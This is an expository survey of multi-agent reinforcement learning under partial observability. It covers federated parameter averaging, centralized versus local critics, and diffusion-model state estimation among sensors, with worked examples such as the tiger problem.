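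The first experiment used 20 agents with two actions each, or about a million joint actions, in a randomly generated environment with 20 states. Only a fifth of the possible links were open at a time. Both versions reached the same average return as central controllers that had access to all the rewards, although their value estimates converged more slowly. In the second experiment, ten agents with small neural networks moved towards separate landmarks and received a penalty for collisions. Their returns came close to those of central controllers, even though the proof doesn't cover neural networks.

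Neither comparison includes agents that learn from their own rewards without averaging, so the experiments don't measure how much averaging adds. Every agent also had full information about the state. Zhang and colleagues specified that every agent in the navigation task could see all the positions, as their model requires.

*Finite-Time Analysis of Fully Decentralized Single-Timescale Actor-Critic* (2022) also keeps rewards private and shares critic parameters, but its agents average those parameters only periodically, which reduces communication. *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025) applies critic averaging to MADDPG, another actor-critic method. In one of its algorithms, each agent stores only its own observations, so the averaged critic no longer takes the state as input.

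### Federated averaging

Horizontal federated reinforcement learning usually averages policies as well as critics. The standard method is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2017 to train a shared model on data that stays on mobile devices. Each agent starts from the same parameters and trains for a while on its own data. It then sends its parameters θᵢ to a server, which computes their mean and sends it back:

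θ̄ = (1/N) · Σᵢ θᵢ, then θᵢ ← θ̄ for every agent

Averaging the critics' parameters this way is the consensus step from the previous algorithm, with every pair of agents linked and all weights equal. The agents typically act in separate copies of an environment, so agent 1's state gives no information about agent 2's.

Averaging also requires networks of the same shape whose inputs have the same meaning. FedRL's two agents see 3×3 and 5×5 blocks of cells, so their first layers have different numbers of weights. If the shapes match but the inputs differ, the result may be meaningless. For example, if one agent learns a weight of +1 for a temperature and another learns −1 for a pressure, the weights average to 0 and the averaged network uses neither input.

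### Why an averaged policy can't recover a private observation

Suppose these obstacles don't arise, and agent i receives a policy with averaged parameters that takes only its own history hᵢ as input. Let Πᵢ be the set of all policies that choose agent i's actions from hᵢ, and hold the other agents' policies π₋ᵢ fixed. The best value that agent i can reach with its own history is

Vᵢ* = max V(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) over all πᵢ in Πᵢ

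When training ends, θ̄ is a fixed list of numbers. The policy with these parameters is still a function of hᵢ, so it belongs to Πᵢ. Therefore

V(π_θ̄, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Vᵢ*

The value of θ̄ depends on chance events during training. But if a new episode is independent of the training data, the inequality holds for every possible value of θ̄, so it also holds on average.

The proof doesn't depend on how the server computed θ̄ or on how many agents contributed. In the two-bit game, Vᵢ* is 1/2 for agent 1. If every agent in a team uses an averaged policy, the team still can't beat the best joint policy that uses no communication, which earns −4 in the two-step tiger problem. Averaging might help a team find that policy, since agents with identical parameters can follow the same convention, such as always choosing the left door.

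The limit doesn't apply to agents that exchange beliefs about the current state over a network while they act, because their policies take more than hᵢ as input.

### Facts that don't change between episodes

The proof assumes that new episodes are independent of the training data. That assumption fails when part of the state stays the same across episodes. Suppose a single coin flip sets x₂ in the two-bit game for all episodes, during both training and execution. Agent 1 can learn from its rewards whether to answer x₁ or 1 − x₁. Its parameters then effectively store x₂, and it earns a reward of 1 in every episode.

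Averaging can pass on facts of this kind. If two robots explore different wings of the same building, a network trained on both robots' experience can store a map of the whole building, and each robot can use it in rooms it has never visited. Parameters can also store how the environment behaves. In the tiger problem, agents can learn that their hearing is 85% accurate, but not where the tiger will be in the next episode. Zhuo and colleagues tested FedRL's grid-world agents on maps that were not in the training data, so the parameters could not contain those maps.

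Facts that change slowly are an intermediate case. Suppose x₂ flips with probability 0.1 between episodes. An agent whose parameters reflect x₂ as it was k episodes ago answers correctly with probability

(1 + 0.8ᵏ) / 2

This is 90% if the parameters are one episode old and about 55% if they are ten episodes old. So frequent averaging can act as a slow form of communication, but it can't transmit a fact that is new in every episode.

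### More data and faster learning

The main benefit of averaging is that each agent learns from the others' experience. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) quantify this benefit for the FedSARSA algorithm in *Finite-Time Analysis of On-Policy Heterogeneous Federated Reinforcement Learning*. The agents act in separate environments with the same states and actions but possibly different rewards and transition probabilities. Each agent sees the full state of its own environment, so the problem does not involve partial observability.

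SARSA is a learning rule that estimates the values of actions under the agent's current policy and uses those estimates to improve the policy. In FedSARSA, each agent applies this rule for K steps with a linear value function, and then a server averages the agents' parameters. Between rounds of averaging, each agent's parameters move towards a solution that suits its own environment, a problem known as client drift. The analysis requires that small changes in the estimates cause only small changes in the policy, which rules out always taking the action with the highest estimated value.

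If N agents each collect T samples, the expected squared error in the parameters is at most of the order of

1 / (N · T) + (ε_r + ε_p)²

apart from constants, logarithms and terms that shrink faster. Here ε_r is the largest difference between two agents' rewards for the same state and action, as a fraction of the maximum reward, and ε_p measures how much their transition probabilities differ. In identical environments, the second term is zero, and ten agents need about a tenth as many samples each as one agent alone. In different environments, the second term remains no matter how much data the agents collect.

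For example, if three agents with rewards of 3, 1 and −1 share one environment and want to maximize their average reward, an estimate of 1 is correct. But if they act in separate environments and each wants to maximize its own reward, the same estimate is wrong by 2 for agents 1 and 3.

Sharing can still help at first. Suppose each observed reward has noise with a standard deviation of 10. After T samples, agent 1's own estimate has an expected squared error of 100/T, while the average of all three agents' estimates has an error of 100/(3T) + 4. The average is more accurate for up to 16 samples, after which agent 1 does better alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the shared solution as a starting point that each agent refines with its own data.

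Their simulations, with 100 states and 100 actions, match the theory across different numbers of agents and degrees of difference between them. But the discount factor is only 0.2, meaning a reward one step ahead counts for 20% of its value, so the agents have little need to plan. *Convergence Guarantees for Federated SARSA with Local Training and Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) also studies this algorithm when agents differ.

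### Averaging the part that interprets images

Later methods average only the parts of a model that should be useful in every environment. *Approximated Behavioral Metric-based State Projection for Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, An and Lu, 2025) introduces FedRAG for agents that learn from images. Each agent has an encoder, which turns an image into a short list of numbers, and its own policy and critic. The server averages only the encoders.

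FedRAG trains each encoder to place two states close together if they lead to similar rewards. The target distance between states s₁ and s₂ is

d(s₁, s₂) = |difference in expected reward| + γ · d(expected next states)

where γ discounts the future. The encoder can then ignore details, such as the background, that don't affect rewards. An extra term in the training objective penalizes each agent's encoder for moving away from the average. Its strength is λ, and the version that Guo and colleagues call FedAvg is the same system with λ = 0.

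Guo and colleagues gave each agent a simulated body or object with slightly different dimensions, such as a longer or shorter pole to balance. The agents trained for 500,000 steps, and the server averaged their encoders every four episodes. Each agent was then tested in its own environment and in the others'. With λ = 0.001, FedRAG outperformed both FedAvg and separate training in other agents' pole-balancing environments. In an agent's own environment, it performed about as well as separate training on every task except a walking task, where it learned faster and earned more reward in all environments. When the number of agents rose from one to four, FedAvg became much worse in other agents' environments, while FedRAG remained stable.

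The agents thus learned to cope with environments whose fixed dimensions they had not trained on. They had little need for another agent's observations, because each agent received its own last three images together. A single image doesn't show how fast an object is moving, but the three images supplied most of that information.

Guo and colleagues also argue that FedRAG protects private observations to some extent, because the encoder's objective involves only encoded states and rewards. But the agents compute the encoded states from their private images, so the images still influence the parameters the agents send. The paper doesn't test this protection against an attack.

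### Keeping observation statistics local

Agents that do the same task can have inputs on different scales. Suppose one robot's speeds range up to 1 and its network multiplies them by a weight of 10, while a second robot's speeds range up to 10 and its network uses a weight of 1. Both networks produce outputs of up to 10. Averaging the weights gives both networks a weight of 5.5, so the outputs range up to 5.5 for the first robot and 55 for the second.

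Pang, Ni and Zhong (2025), in *Personalized Observation Normalization for Federated Reinforcement Learning in Simulation Environments with Heterogeneity*, address this by having each agent rescale its own observations before they enter the network:

x̃ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

The agent computes the running mean μ and variance σ² from its own data and never shares them. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The server averages the policy and critic networks as usual.

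They tested this on three simulated robots, with three agents per robot whose limbs differed in length. The scores are averages over five runs:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training | 1,923 | 2,168 | 2,304 |
| Averaged networks | 2,239 | 3,370 | 2,931 |
| Averaged networks, local normalization | 3,938 | 4,354 | 3,532 |

On HalfCheetah, averaging alone adds 316 points and local normalization adds another 1,699. But normalizing observations can also help an agent that trains alone, and the comparison doesn't include such an agent, so some of the 1,699-point gain may be unrelated to averaging.

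Pang and colleagues also tried sharing the means and variances, which made training on HalfCheetah unstable. They conclude that these statistics have to stay local. Their formula for sharing them may have contributed to the instability, because it averages the agents' variances and ignores the differences between their means. If two agents' inputs have means of 0 and 10 and variances of 1, the formula gives a variance of 1, but the variance of the combined data is 26.

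Every agent in these tests observed the state of its own robot. However, a fully shared policy has no information about the length of the limbs it controls, which is fixed for each agent. Averaging tends to erase such information when it differs between agents, while local parameters can preserve it.

### A shared network with personal policies

Wang, Yang and Su (2026), in *Collaborative Yet Personalized Policy Training*, take this further by giving each agent its own policy. In their algorithm, pFedAC, agent k estimates the value of a state as

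V(s) = φ(s)ᵀ · B · ωₖ

The features φ(s) are given in advance. All agents share a matrix B, which reduces the features to a smaller set of combinations. Each agent learns its own weights ωₖ for these combinations, and the server averages only B.

Wang and colleagues prove that with K agents and T rounds of communication, the critics' mean squared error and the squared gradient of the policies' expected reward both shrink at least as fast as 1/√(TK), ignoring logarithms and the effect of discounting. As the gradient shrinks, the policies approach points where small changes no longer help. They describe this rate as a linear speed-up in the number of agents, but the result assumes that each agent collects trajectories of K² steps in every round. More agents therefore reduce the number of rounds, but the theorem doesn't establish that each agent needs fewer steps in total.

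The experiments use a related design with neural networks. Six agents each control the same simulated one-legged robot, but through different action maps. An action map reorders the policy's three motor commands and multiplies them by a constant, so the same command moves the robot differently for different agents. The server averages the two hidden layers of the agents' networks, while each agent keeps its own output layers. Wang and colleagues compared this design with separate training and with full averaging. The table gives ratios of average returns after 400,000 steps per agent, over three runs, with the last column calculated from the other two:

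| Action maps | Shared layers vs. separate training | Shared layers vs. full averaging | Full averaging vs. separate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two maps, three agents each | 2.04 | 1.40 | 1.46 |
| Six different maps | 2.63 | 3.78 | 0.70 |

With two maps, full averaging is about 46% better than separate training, but with six it is about 30% worse. A fully averaged policy gives every agent the same command for the same observation, but the six agents need different commands. Personal output layers solve this because each agent can store its own map in them. A policy with memory might instead infer the map from the effects of its first few commands.

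The agents all receive the same kind of observation of their own robot, and none needs to know what another agent currently sees. The shared layers contain general knowledge about controlling the robot that is also useful to new agents. Wang and colleagues copied these layers into a new agent with no action map and trained only its output layers, about 1.5% of the parameters. After 400,000 steps, it scored 1,328, compared with 245 for an agent trained from scratch. With a multiplier smaller than any used in training, the scores were 701 and 200.

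## Critics that see everything during training

Besides averaging parameters, another way to pool during training is to train each agent's policy with a critic that has more information than the agent. The policy still takes only the agent's own history as input, but the critic can take every agent's observations, or even the true state, because the agents don't need the critic after training. This is called centralized training for decentralized execution. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes it as the most common approach in multi-agent reinforcement learning.

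Centralized training for decentralized execution has no formal definition. Amato uses the term for any method that relies on information or coordination available during learning but not at execution. In practice this usually requires a simulator, which can record the true state. Amato traces the idea to planning for Dec-POMDPs, where one planner computes every agent's policy, and before that to research on team decisions in the 1950s and 1960s.

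MADDPG and COMA made centralized critics standard. MADDPG (Lowe et al., 2017) gives each agent its own critic, so it also works for agents with different rewards. Each critic takes all the agents' observations and actions as input. COMA (Foerster et al., 2018) trains a team with one critic that takes the true state. It judges an agent's action by comparing its value with the average value of the agent's possible actions, while holding the other agents' actions fixed.

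Many later systems adopted critics of this kind, and their designers credited these critics with better cooperation, lower variance and more stable training. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) shows that in theory these benefits don't follow, and that some centralized critics make learning worse.

### Four critics

The methods they analyse all use policy gradients. Agent i's policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) gives the probability of action aᵢ after history hᵢ. Training adjusts the policy's parameters in the direction

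gᵢ = E[ Q · ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) ]

apart from a constant factor. Here ∇ log πᵢ is the change in parameters that makes the action more likely, and Q is the critic's value for the action. E is an average over the histories, states and actions that occur in training. Actions with high values therefore become more likely at the expense of the others.

The four critics differ only in the inputs to Q. Below, h is the joint history, a is the joint action and s is the state:

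| Critic | Policy gradient for agent i | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Local history | E[ Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) · ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ \| hᵢ) ] | Independent actor-critic |
| Joint history | E[ Q(h, a) · ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ \| hᵢ) ] | A variant of COMA |
| State | E[ Q(s, a) · ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ \| hᵢ) ] | COMA |
| History-state | E[ Q(h, s, a) · ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ \| hᵢ) ] | MAPPO |

The theory assumes that each critic has already learned its values exactly. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, and much of the case for centralized critics depends on what happens when those values are inexact.

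### Why a joint critic gives the same update on average

The local critic's value is the average of the joint critic's values over everything that agent i can't observe:

Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = E[ Q(h, a) | hᵢ, aᵢ ]

The factor ∇ log πᵢ depends only on hᵢ and aᵢ, so it is the same for every term in this average. Averaging the joint critic's updates over the other agents' histories and actions therefore gives exactly the local critic's update. A local critic does this averaging while learning the values, but a joint critic leaves it to the policy updates.

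In the two-bit game, for example, a joint critic assigns each of agent 1's answers a value of 1 in half of the episodes and 0 in the other half, depending on x₂. A local critic always assigns both answers a value of 1/2. With either critic, agent 1 has no reason on average to prefer one answer.

A joint critic doesn't make cooperation easier either. Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with the Climb Game, in which two agents each choose one of three actions, without any observations, and share the reward:

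| | Agent 1: A | Agent 1: B | Agent 1: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 2: A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 2: B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 2: C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

A joint critic soon learns that the agents earn 11 if both choose A. But if agent 2 is still choosing at random, the values agent 1 receives average (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 ≈ −6.3 for A, −7.7 for B and 3.7 for C. Agent 2 also does best on average with C, so both agents learn to choose it.

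In 50 runs per method, agents with either type of critic converged to both choosing C, which earns 5. A single controller that chose both actions found the reward of 11. Longer training might have changed the agents' result, because it is not an equilibrium. Agent 2 could raise the reward to 6 by switching to B.

### Why the joint critic adds variance

The two critics' updates are equal on average, but the joint critic's vary more from one episode to the next. For the same local history and action, its value changes with what the other agents have observed and done. The extra variance is

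E[ Var( Q(h, a) | hᵢ, aᵢ ) · ‖∇ log πᵢ‖² ]

again apart from a constant factor. This can't be negative, so the joint critic's updates have at least as much variance as the local critic's.

Some of this variance comes from the other agents' actions. In Lyu and colleagues' Morning Game, one agent chooses cereal or pickles for breakfast, and the other chooses milk or vodka. Cereal with milk earns 3, pickles with vodka earns 1, and the other combinations earn nothing. If both agents choose at random, a local critic always estimates the value of cereal at 1.5 and pickles at 0.5. A joint critic estimates cereal at 3 and pickles at 0 when the other agent chooses milk, and cereal at 0 and pickles at 1 when it chooses vodka. Both critics' estimates are higher for cereal on average, but the joint critic's estimate is higher for pickles whenever the other agent chooses vodka.

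The rest of the variance comes from the other agents' observations. In the Guess Game, two agents each see a random bit and must guess the other's. They earn 10 if both guess correctly, −10 if both are wrong, and 0 otherwise. If they guess at random, a local critic assigns every guess a value of 0. A joint critic assigns 10 a quarter of the time, −10 a quarter of the time, and 0 otherwise, so its values have a variance of 50. These differences can't improve an agent's guesses, because its own bit is unrelated to the one it has to guess.

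### Why a state critic can't credit listening

A joint critic can make learning noisier, but its updates are correct on average. A critic that takes the state without the history can produce updates that are wrong even on average, so *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls such critics unsound for Dec-POMDPs in general.

The correct value of a joint action after history h is an average over the states the agents could be in:

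Q(h, a) = E[ Q(h, s, a) | h ]

A state critic's updates replace this with E[ Q(s, a) | h ], where Q(s, a) averages over all the histories that can lead to state s. In some of those histories the agents are well informed, and in others they have no idea where the tiger is.

To prove that the two averages can differ, Lyu and colleagues consider two joint histories under which each state has the same probability, but after which the agents behave differently. The correct values of these histories usually differ, but the state critic's average must be the same for both, so it is wrong for at least one.

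They illustrate the problem with a version of the tiger problem that ends when an agent opens a door. The agents listen twice, and each then opens the door its own readings favour, choosing at random if they are split. The table shows the value of both agents listening at the next step:

| What the agents have heard so far | Correct value | State critic's value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −16.2 | −18.2 |
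| Both heard the tiger on the left once | −1.0 | −18.2 |
| One heard it on the left, the other on the right | −52.7 | −18.2 |
| Both heard it on the left twice | 17.9 | −18.2 |

Lyu and colleagues give the values for the first and last rows, and the other two follow from the same policies. They print 19.9 for the last row, which leaves out the 2-point penalty for listening again. In the first and third rows, the tiger is equally likely to be on either side, but the correct values differ by more than 36 points. Agents with contradictory readings are likely to open different doors.

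The state critic's value is always −18.2 because the tiger's location doesn't indicate how often the agents have listened or what they heard. This value is slightly wrong even at the start. The agents listen at two of every three steps, so the critic's estimate corresponds to an average of three rounds of listening instead of two.

Such errors can teach an agent not to gather information. Suppose a single agent faces the two doors. It earns 20 for the treasure, −50 for the tiger and −2 for listening, and the episode ends when it opens a door. It listens first in only 5% of episodes, then opens the door more likely to hide the treasure. In the rest, it opens a door at random, which earns −15 on average. Listening first earns an average of 7.5 (9.5 from opening the door, minus 2 for listening), so the agent should learn to listen more.

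Actor-critic methods often judge an action by its advantage, the amount by which it improves on the current value V:

advantage = reward + V(after) − V(before)

For a state critic, V depends only on where the tiger is. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so the two values cancel:

−2 + V(s) − V(s) = −2

When the critic learns from one-step estimates like this, V(s) settles at about −13.9. The advantage of opening a random door is then −15 + 13.9 = −1.1. Listening appears worse, so training makes it even rarer. Listening would appear better only if the agent already listened in more than about 9% of episodes.

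A history critic assigns a value of −13.9 to an agent that has heard nothing and 9.5 to one that has a reading, so it gives listening an advantage of −2 + 9.5 + 13.9 = 21.4. The fast planning method that missed the best four-step plan in the tiger problem undervalued listening for a related reason.

Lyu and colleagues say the bias can be unbounded, though they don't prove it. A simple argument for this is that multiplying every reward by 1,000 also multiplies the error by 1,000, so no fixed limit can hold for all problems.

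### Adding the history back

A history-state critic avoids the bias because it keeps histories separate. In the last row of the table, both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice. Listening again and then opening the right-hand door is worth 18 if the tiger is on the left and −52 if it is on the right. Given the readings, the probabilities are about 0.999 and 0.001, so the average is 17.9, which is the correct value. The same argument applies to every history, so the policy gradient is also correct on average.

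The cost is more variance. The critic's value now depends on the state as well as on the other agents' histories and actions. Lyu and colleagues prove that

Var(history-state) ≥ Var(joint history) ≥ Var(local history)

where each term is the variance of the updates that critic produces. In one of their examples, a barista doesn't know whether a customer wants coffee or tea, and earns 1 for the right drink and −1 for the wrong one. If both preferences are equally likely, a history critic always values serving tea at 0. A critic that also takes the customer's preference as input gives 1 or −1, which is a variance of 1.

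A state critic causes no bias if the algorithm uses it only as a baseline. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Understanding of State-Based Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that some methods update the policy with the rewards the agent actually collected over the rest of the episode and subtract the state's value only to reduce noise. In the single-agent example, listening would then score 7.5 + 13.9 = 21.4 on average, and opening a random door would still score −1.1. The state's value doesn't depend on which action the agent chose, so subtracting it can't favour one action over another.

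### Experiments

Lyu and colleagues compared the critics on many standard tasks, usually with 20 runs per method, and report most of the results as learning curves. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had already compared local and joint critics on many of them:

| Environment | Local critic compared with joint critic |
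|---|---|
| Go Together, Merge, Predator and Prey, Small Box Pushing, StarCraft | Similar performance |
| Tiger problem | Local better. Agents with a joint critic stopped listening and opened an agreed door at once |
| Cleaner, a maze where agents earn rewards for visiting new cells | Local better. Agents with a joint critic both took the longer of two paths instead of splitting up |
| Antipodal, Cross and Find Treasure, which are navigation tasks | Local more reliable. Some runs with a joint critic struggled to reach the best solution |
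| Capture Target, where agents must catch a moving target at the same time | Joint fell behind as the grid grew to 12×12 |
| Move Box, where agents must push a box together | Both settled for a nearby goal worth 10 instead of a distant one worth 100 |

In the tiger problem, always opening the same door without listening gives an average reward of −15. Lyu and colleagues attribute this behavior to the variance of the joint critic's updates. Agents whose policies keep changing rarely open the correct door together, so they learn to avoid the −100 penalty for opening different doors.

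This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate variance from other differences between the critics. In Capture Target, for example, the 2021 paper argues that a larger grid increases the variance caused by other agents' observations "and nothing else", a phrase the 2024 paper omits when it makes the same argument. But a larger grid also gives the joint critic more combinations of histories to learn.

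The comparisons between state, joint-history and history-state critics gave more varied results. In the tiger problem, the joint-history critic clearly beat the state critic, and the history-state critic did best. The history-state critic also had a clear advantage in Box Pushing, Cleaner, and Predator and Prey, especially later in training. In Box Pushing and Cleaner, agents see only nearby cells and have to work out where their partners are.

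In StarCraft, however, the state critic performed best in most of the battles that Lyu and colleagues tested with COMA. It also did better in Move Box, where it helped the agents reach the distant goal. They suggest that its bias happened to push the agents out of a poor solution. That may be right, but bias could just as easily push agents away from a good solution.

In a recycling task, two robots can collect small items alone but must act together to collect large ones. Each sees only its own battery level, so it has to estimate its partner's from past observations. With each of the three critics, the robots learned to collect only small items, which is not the best solution.

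The critics' results differed little on most tasks. Lyu and colleagues argue that this is because the agents often need little more than their current observation. In one task, for instance, agents that can't see each other must meet on a grid. They can learn to go to a fixed place, such as the centre, and wait there. In StarCraft, units outside an agent's sight are usually too far away to affect its next decision.

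A state critic is unbiased if each agent acts only on its current observation and the state completely determines that observation. The state then determines how the agents will behave, so their histories add nothing. Lyu and colleagues say this holds in the simulations in which Lowe and colleagues tested MADDPG, so success there is weak evidence that such a critic will work when agents have to gather information. Tessera and colleagues found that fewer than half of 37 cooperative scenarios needed memory, which suggests that such weak tests are common.

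### The case for centralized critics

The best argument for centralized critics is that their values can be easier to learn. After five rounds of listening in the tiger problem, an agent could have heard any of 32 sequences of readings, and the pair could have heard any of 1,024, but there are still only two states. A neural network has to work out which parts of a long history matter, even though it doesn't have to learn a separate value for each history. A state is often a short list of the facts that determine the reward, while observations may be images.

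A local critic is also harder to train. In the Morning Game, the reward for cereal is sometimes 3 and sometimes 0, so the critic has to estimate the average and revise it whenever the other agent's policy changes. A joint critic takes the drink as input too, so it can learn the rewards for the four combinations from one example of each. In longer tasks, the joint critic's values also change as the policies change, but it has less randomness to average out.

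Lyu and colleagues therefore describe the choice as a trade-off. Giving a critic more information tends to reduce errors in its learned values, but increases the variance of the policy updates. The local critic has the best properties in theory, but its values are the hardest to learn.

Strong systems also use centralized critics. Baker and colleagues (2020) used one with access to the state to train hide-and-seek agents that learned to use tools. MAPPO's critic takes both state and history as input. But such systems show only that a centralized critic can work, since their designers usually don't test the same system with a local critic. Independent learners such as IPPO have also performed well.

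Lyu and colleagues recommend a history-state critic for an unfamiliar task. They advise against a state critic when agents have to gather information, and recommend local critics when centralized training is impractical, for example because there is no simulator.

### What the policy can use at execution

Centralized training can help agents find a better policy among those they are able to carry out. In the Climb Game, for example, agents can earn the reward of 11 without communicating, because they can agree during training that both will always choose A. A planner with access to the joint critic's values could find this pair of actions immediately and assign each agent its part. Ordinary policy-gradient training doesn't find the pair because it averages those values over the other agent's current policy. Lyu and colleagues (2021) suggest looking for ways to make better use of the centralized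 information.

The Guess Game has no such solution. Each agent's bit is independent of the other's, so every pair of policies averages 0, even with a perfect critic during training. Amato describes another approach, which is to learn a centralized policy first and then try to split it into a policy for each agent. This has the same limit, because an agent can't reproduce actions that depend on observations it doesn't receive.

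Agents trained with a centralized critic therefore face the same limit as agents with averaged parameters. In the three-step tiger problem, a good critic might help them find the best policy that uses no communication, which earns 5.2. To earn the 13.0 possible with full sharing, they would have to exchange their readings before opening a door.

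## Combining state estimates in a sensor network

Agents that communicate while they act can each work out which states fit their own history and send the others that estimate instead of raw observations. Wang and colleagues study this approach in their 2025 paper on diffusion models, which is also the source of the earlier definition of a state consistent with a history. Their first example is small enough to solve by hand.

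### Four sensors and one target

Four sensors stand at the corners of a square. Each side of the square is an area, and one of the four areas contains a target. Each sensor observes the two areas next to it. In a layout that fits the paper's description, the numbers of the sensors and areas both run clockwise, so that sensor 1 watches Areas 4 and 1, sensor 2 watches Areas 1 and 2, and so on. Suppose the target is in Area 1:

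| Sensor | Areas it watches | What it observes | Where the target could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 and 1 | Target in Area 1 | Area 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | Target in Area 1 | Area 1 |
| 3 | 2 and 3 | Nothing | Area 1 or 4 |
| 4 | 3 and 4 | Nothing | Area 1 or 2 |

Only Area 1 appears in all four sets, so their intersection is the true state. Sensors 3 and 4 alone could locate the target, because Area 1 is the only area in both of their sets. Any two sensors are enough, because together they watch at least three areas, and if all of those are empty, the target must be in the fourth.

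To track the target, two sensors must scan its area at the same time, and each sensor can scan only the areas next to it. The target is in Area 1, which only sensors 1 and 2 can scan, and both already see it. Sensors 3 and 4 lack information about the state, but having it would not change what they should do at this step. Pooling observations therefore recovers the full state here but does not help the sensors track the target.

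### Sensors that miss the target

In a second version, the sensors next to Areas 1 and 2 fail to notice a target there half the time. They still detect every target in Areas 3 and 4. Suppose all four sensors report nothing:

| Sensor | Where the target could be |
|---|---|
| 1 | Area 1, 2 or 3 |
| 2 | Any area |
| 3 | Area 1, 2 or 4 |
| 4 | Area 1 or 2 |
| All four combined | Area 1 or 2 |

When all four reports are empty, areas 1 and 2 are equally likely and no way of combining the reports can tell them apart, so the problem is not collectively observable. If the target is equally likely to be in any area and the sensors' misses are independent, all four reports are empty in one case out of eight. In the rest, at least one sensor sees the target.

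Pooling observations now helps the sensors act. If the target is in Area 1, sensors 1 and 2 detect it simultaneously only a quarter of the time, but at least one of them detects it three-quarters of the time and can alert the other. Sharing is therefore more useful when sensors are unreliable, even though the state is harder to recover.

### How a diffusion model represents possible states

Listing every possible state is easy with four areas but impractical in a StarCraft battle, where the state includes the position and health of every unit. Wang and colleagues therefore use a diffusion model, a type of neural network best known for generating images. Training takes a true state s, adds random noise to it, and adjusts the network f to recover s from the noisy version y and an agent's history hᵢ. It minimizes the average squared error

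E[ ‖s − f(hᵢ, y)‖² ]

All agents share the same network. Like a critic that sees the state, this method needs access to true states during training.

The network can't be certain which state produced y. Its best output is an average of the states consistent with hᵢ, in which each state's weight is its probability given y. For example, sensor 3 considers Areas 1 and 4 equally likely. If a state is a list of four numbers, with 1 for the target's area and 0 for the others, the ideal output for sensor 3 is (p, 0, 0, 1 − p), where

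p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(y₁ − y₄) / σ²))

and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With σ = 0.3, the network turns (0.6, 0, 0, 0.4) into (0.90, 0, 0, 0.10). Feeding this output back in gives (0.9999, 0, 0, 0.0001), and further repetition changes it very little. If y starts out closer to Area 4, it moves towards (0, 0, 0, 1) instead.

These two end points are stable fixed points, so the network leaves them unchanged and moves nearby points towards them. The midpoint (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5) is also a fixed point, but it is unstable because any small displacement towards one area grows with each repetition.

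### What the agents' fixed points have in common

Wang and colleagues prove three results for networks without approximation errors:

- The stable fixed points for an agent's history are exactly the states consistent with that history.
- In a collectively observable problem, the only fixed point that all agents share is the true state.
- In other problems, the shared fixed points are all the states consistent with the joint history.

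Agents with several fixed points can therefore exchange them and keep those they have in common.

The third result needs a condition that the paper doesn't state. The proof assumes that a state consistent with every agent's history is also consistent with the joint history. This is true of the sensors' reports from a single step if their misses are independent, but it can fail for longer histories. Suppose two fair coin flips set bits u and v. Agent 1 sees u, and agent 2 sees u ⊕ v. At the next step, only v remains part of the state, and neither agent observes anything new. Each agent's history is consistent with both values of v, so both values are shared fixed points. But if the agents exchanged their raw observations, they could compute v. State estimates, like honest value estimates, can lose information that is only useful in combination.

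A set of possible states also leaves out how probable each one is. In the tiger problem, no sequence of readings rules out either door, so both agents always have the same two fixed points, and comparing them reveals nothing. The diffusion model does contain some information about probabilities, because more starting points can lead to one state than to another. Wang and colleagues prove that the proportion of starting points leading to each state can match its true probability if the starting points have a suitable distribution. However, the distribution in their proof consists of states drawn with the correct probabilities, plus a little noise, so an agent would already need to know the probabilities to use it.

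### Why approximation errors can empty the intersection

Wang and colleagues tested a larger version with 25 sensors and two targets, and found that the trained networks' fixed points were close to the possible states but not exactly on them. The errors also differed between agents. For example, if the correct value is 1, one agent's fixed point might be at 0.98 and another's at 1.01. The two agents' sets of fixed points then have no point in common, even though each set contains a point close to the true state.

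The paper attributes these errors mainly to the network's limited capacity. If an agent's history changes by a small amount Δh, its fixed point y* moves by approximately

Δy* ≈ (I − ∂f/∂y)⁻¹ · (∂f/∂h) · Δh

where I is the identity matrix. The rank of the matrix that multiplies Δh is the number of independent directions in which the fixed point can move. If the true states vary in more directions than that, the fixed points can't match all of them. In the experiments, fixed points with a lower rank tended to have larger errors. Wider networks, more training data and fewer possible states reduced the errors.

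Wang and colleagues also use the best linear model for predicting states from histories to derive an upper bound on the errors. They argue that a nonlinear network trained on the same data will be more accurate. This is plausible for the training data but not guaranteed for new histories.

### Passing one estimate from agent to agent

Composite diffusion avoids comparing sets of fixed points. The agents instead pass around a single estimate, and each applies the network to it once with its own history. Suppose sensor 3 has settled on the wrong area, and it then exchanges estimates with sensor 4. With ideal networks and σ = 0.3, this happens:

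| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Sensor 3 has settled on Area 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Sensor 4 applies the network | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) |
| Sensor 3 applies the network | (0.996, 0, 0, 0.004) |
| Sensor 4 applies the network | (1.000, 0.000, 0, 0) |

Neither sensor has seen the target, but the estimate reaches Area 1 because that is the only state consistent with both histories.

The full algorithm starts from many random points. It discards a result if small displacements from it would grow, or if any agent's model would move it too far. Wang and colleagues prove that in a collectively observable problem, the error of the remaining estimates is at most the largest error among the agents' own fixed points near the true state. This holds for any order of agents.

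The proof requires every fixed point's error to be less than a sixth of the smallest distance between two states. In the four-sensor example, that distance is √2, so the errors must be below about 0.24. In StarCraft, two states may differ only by a tiny shift in one unit's position, so the condition is unlikely to hold, and only experiments can show how accurate the method is there.

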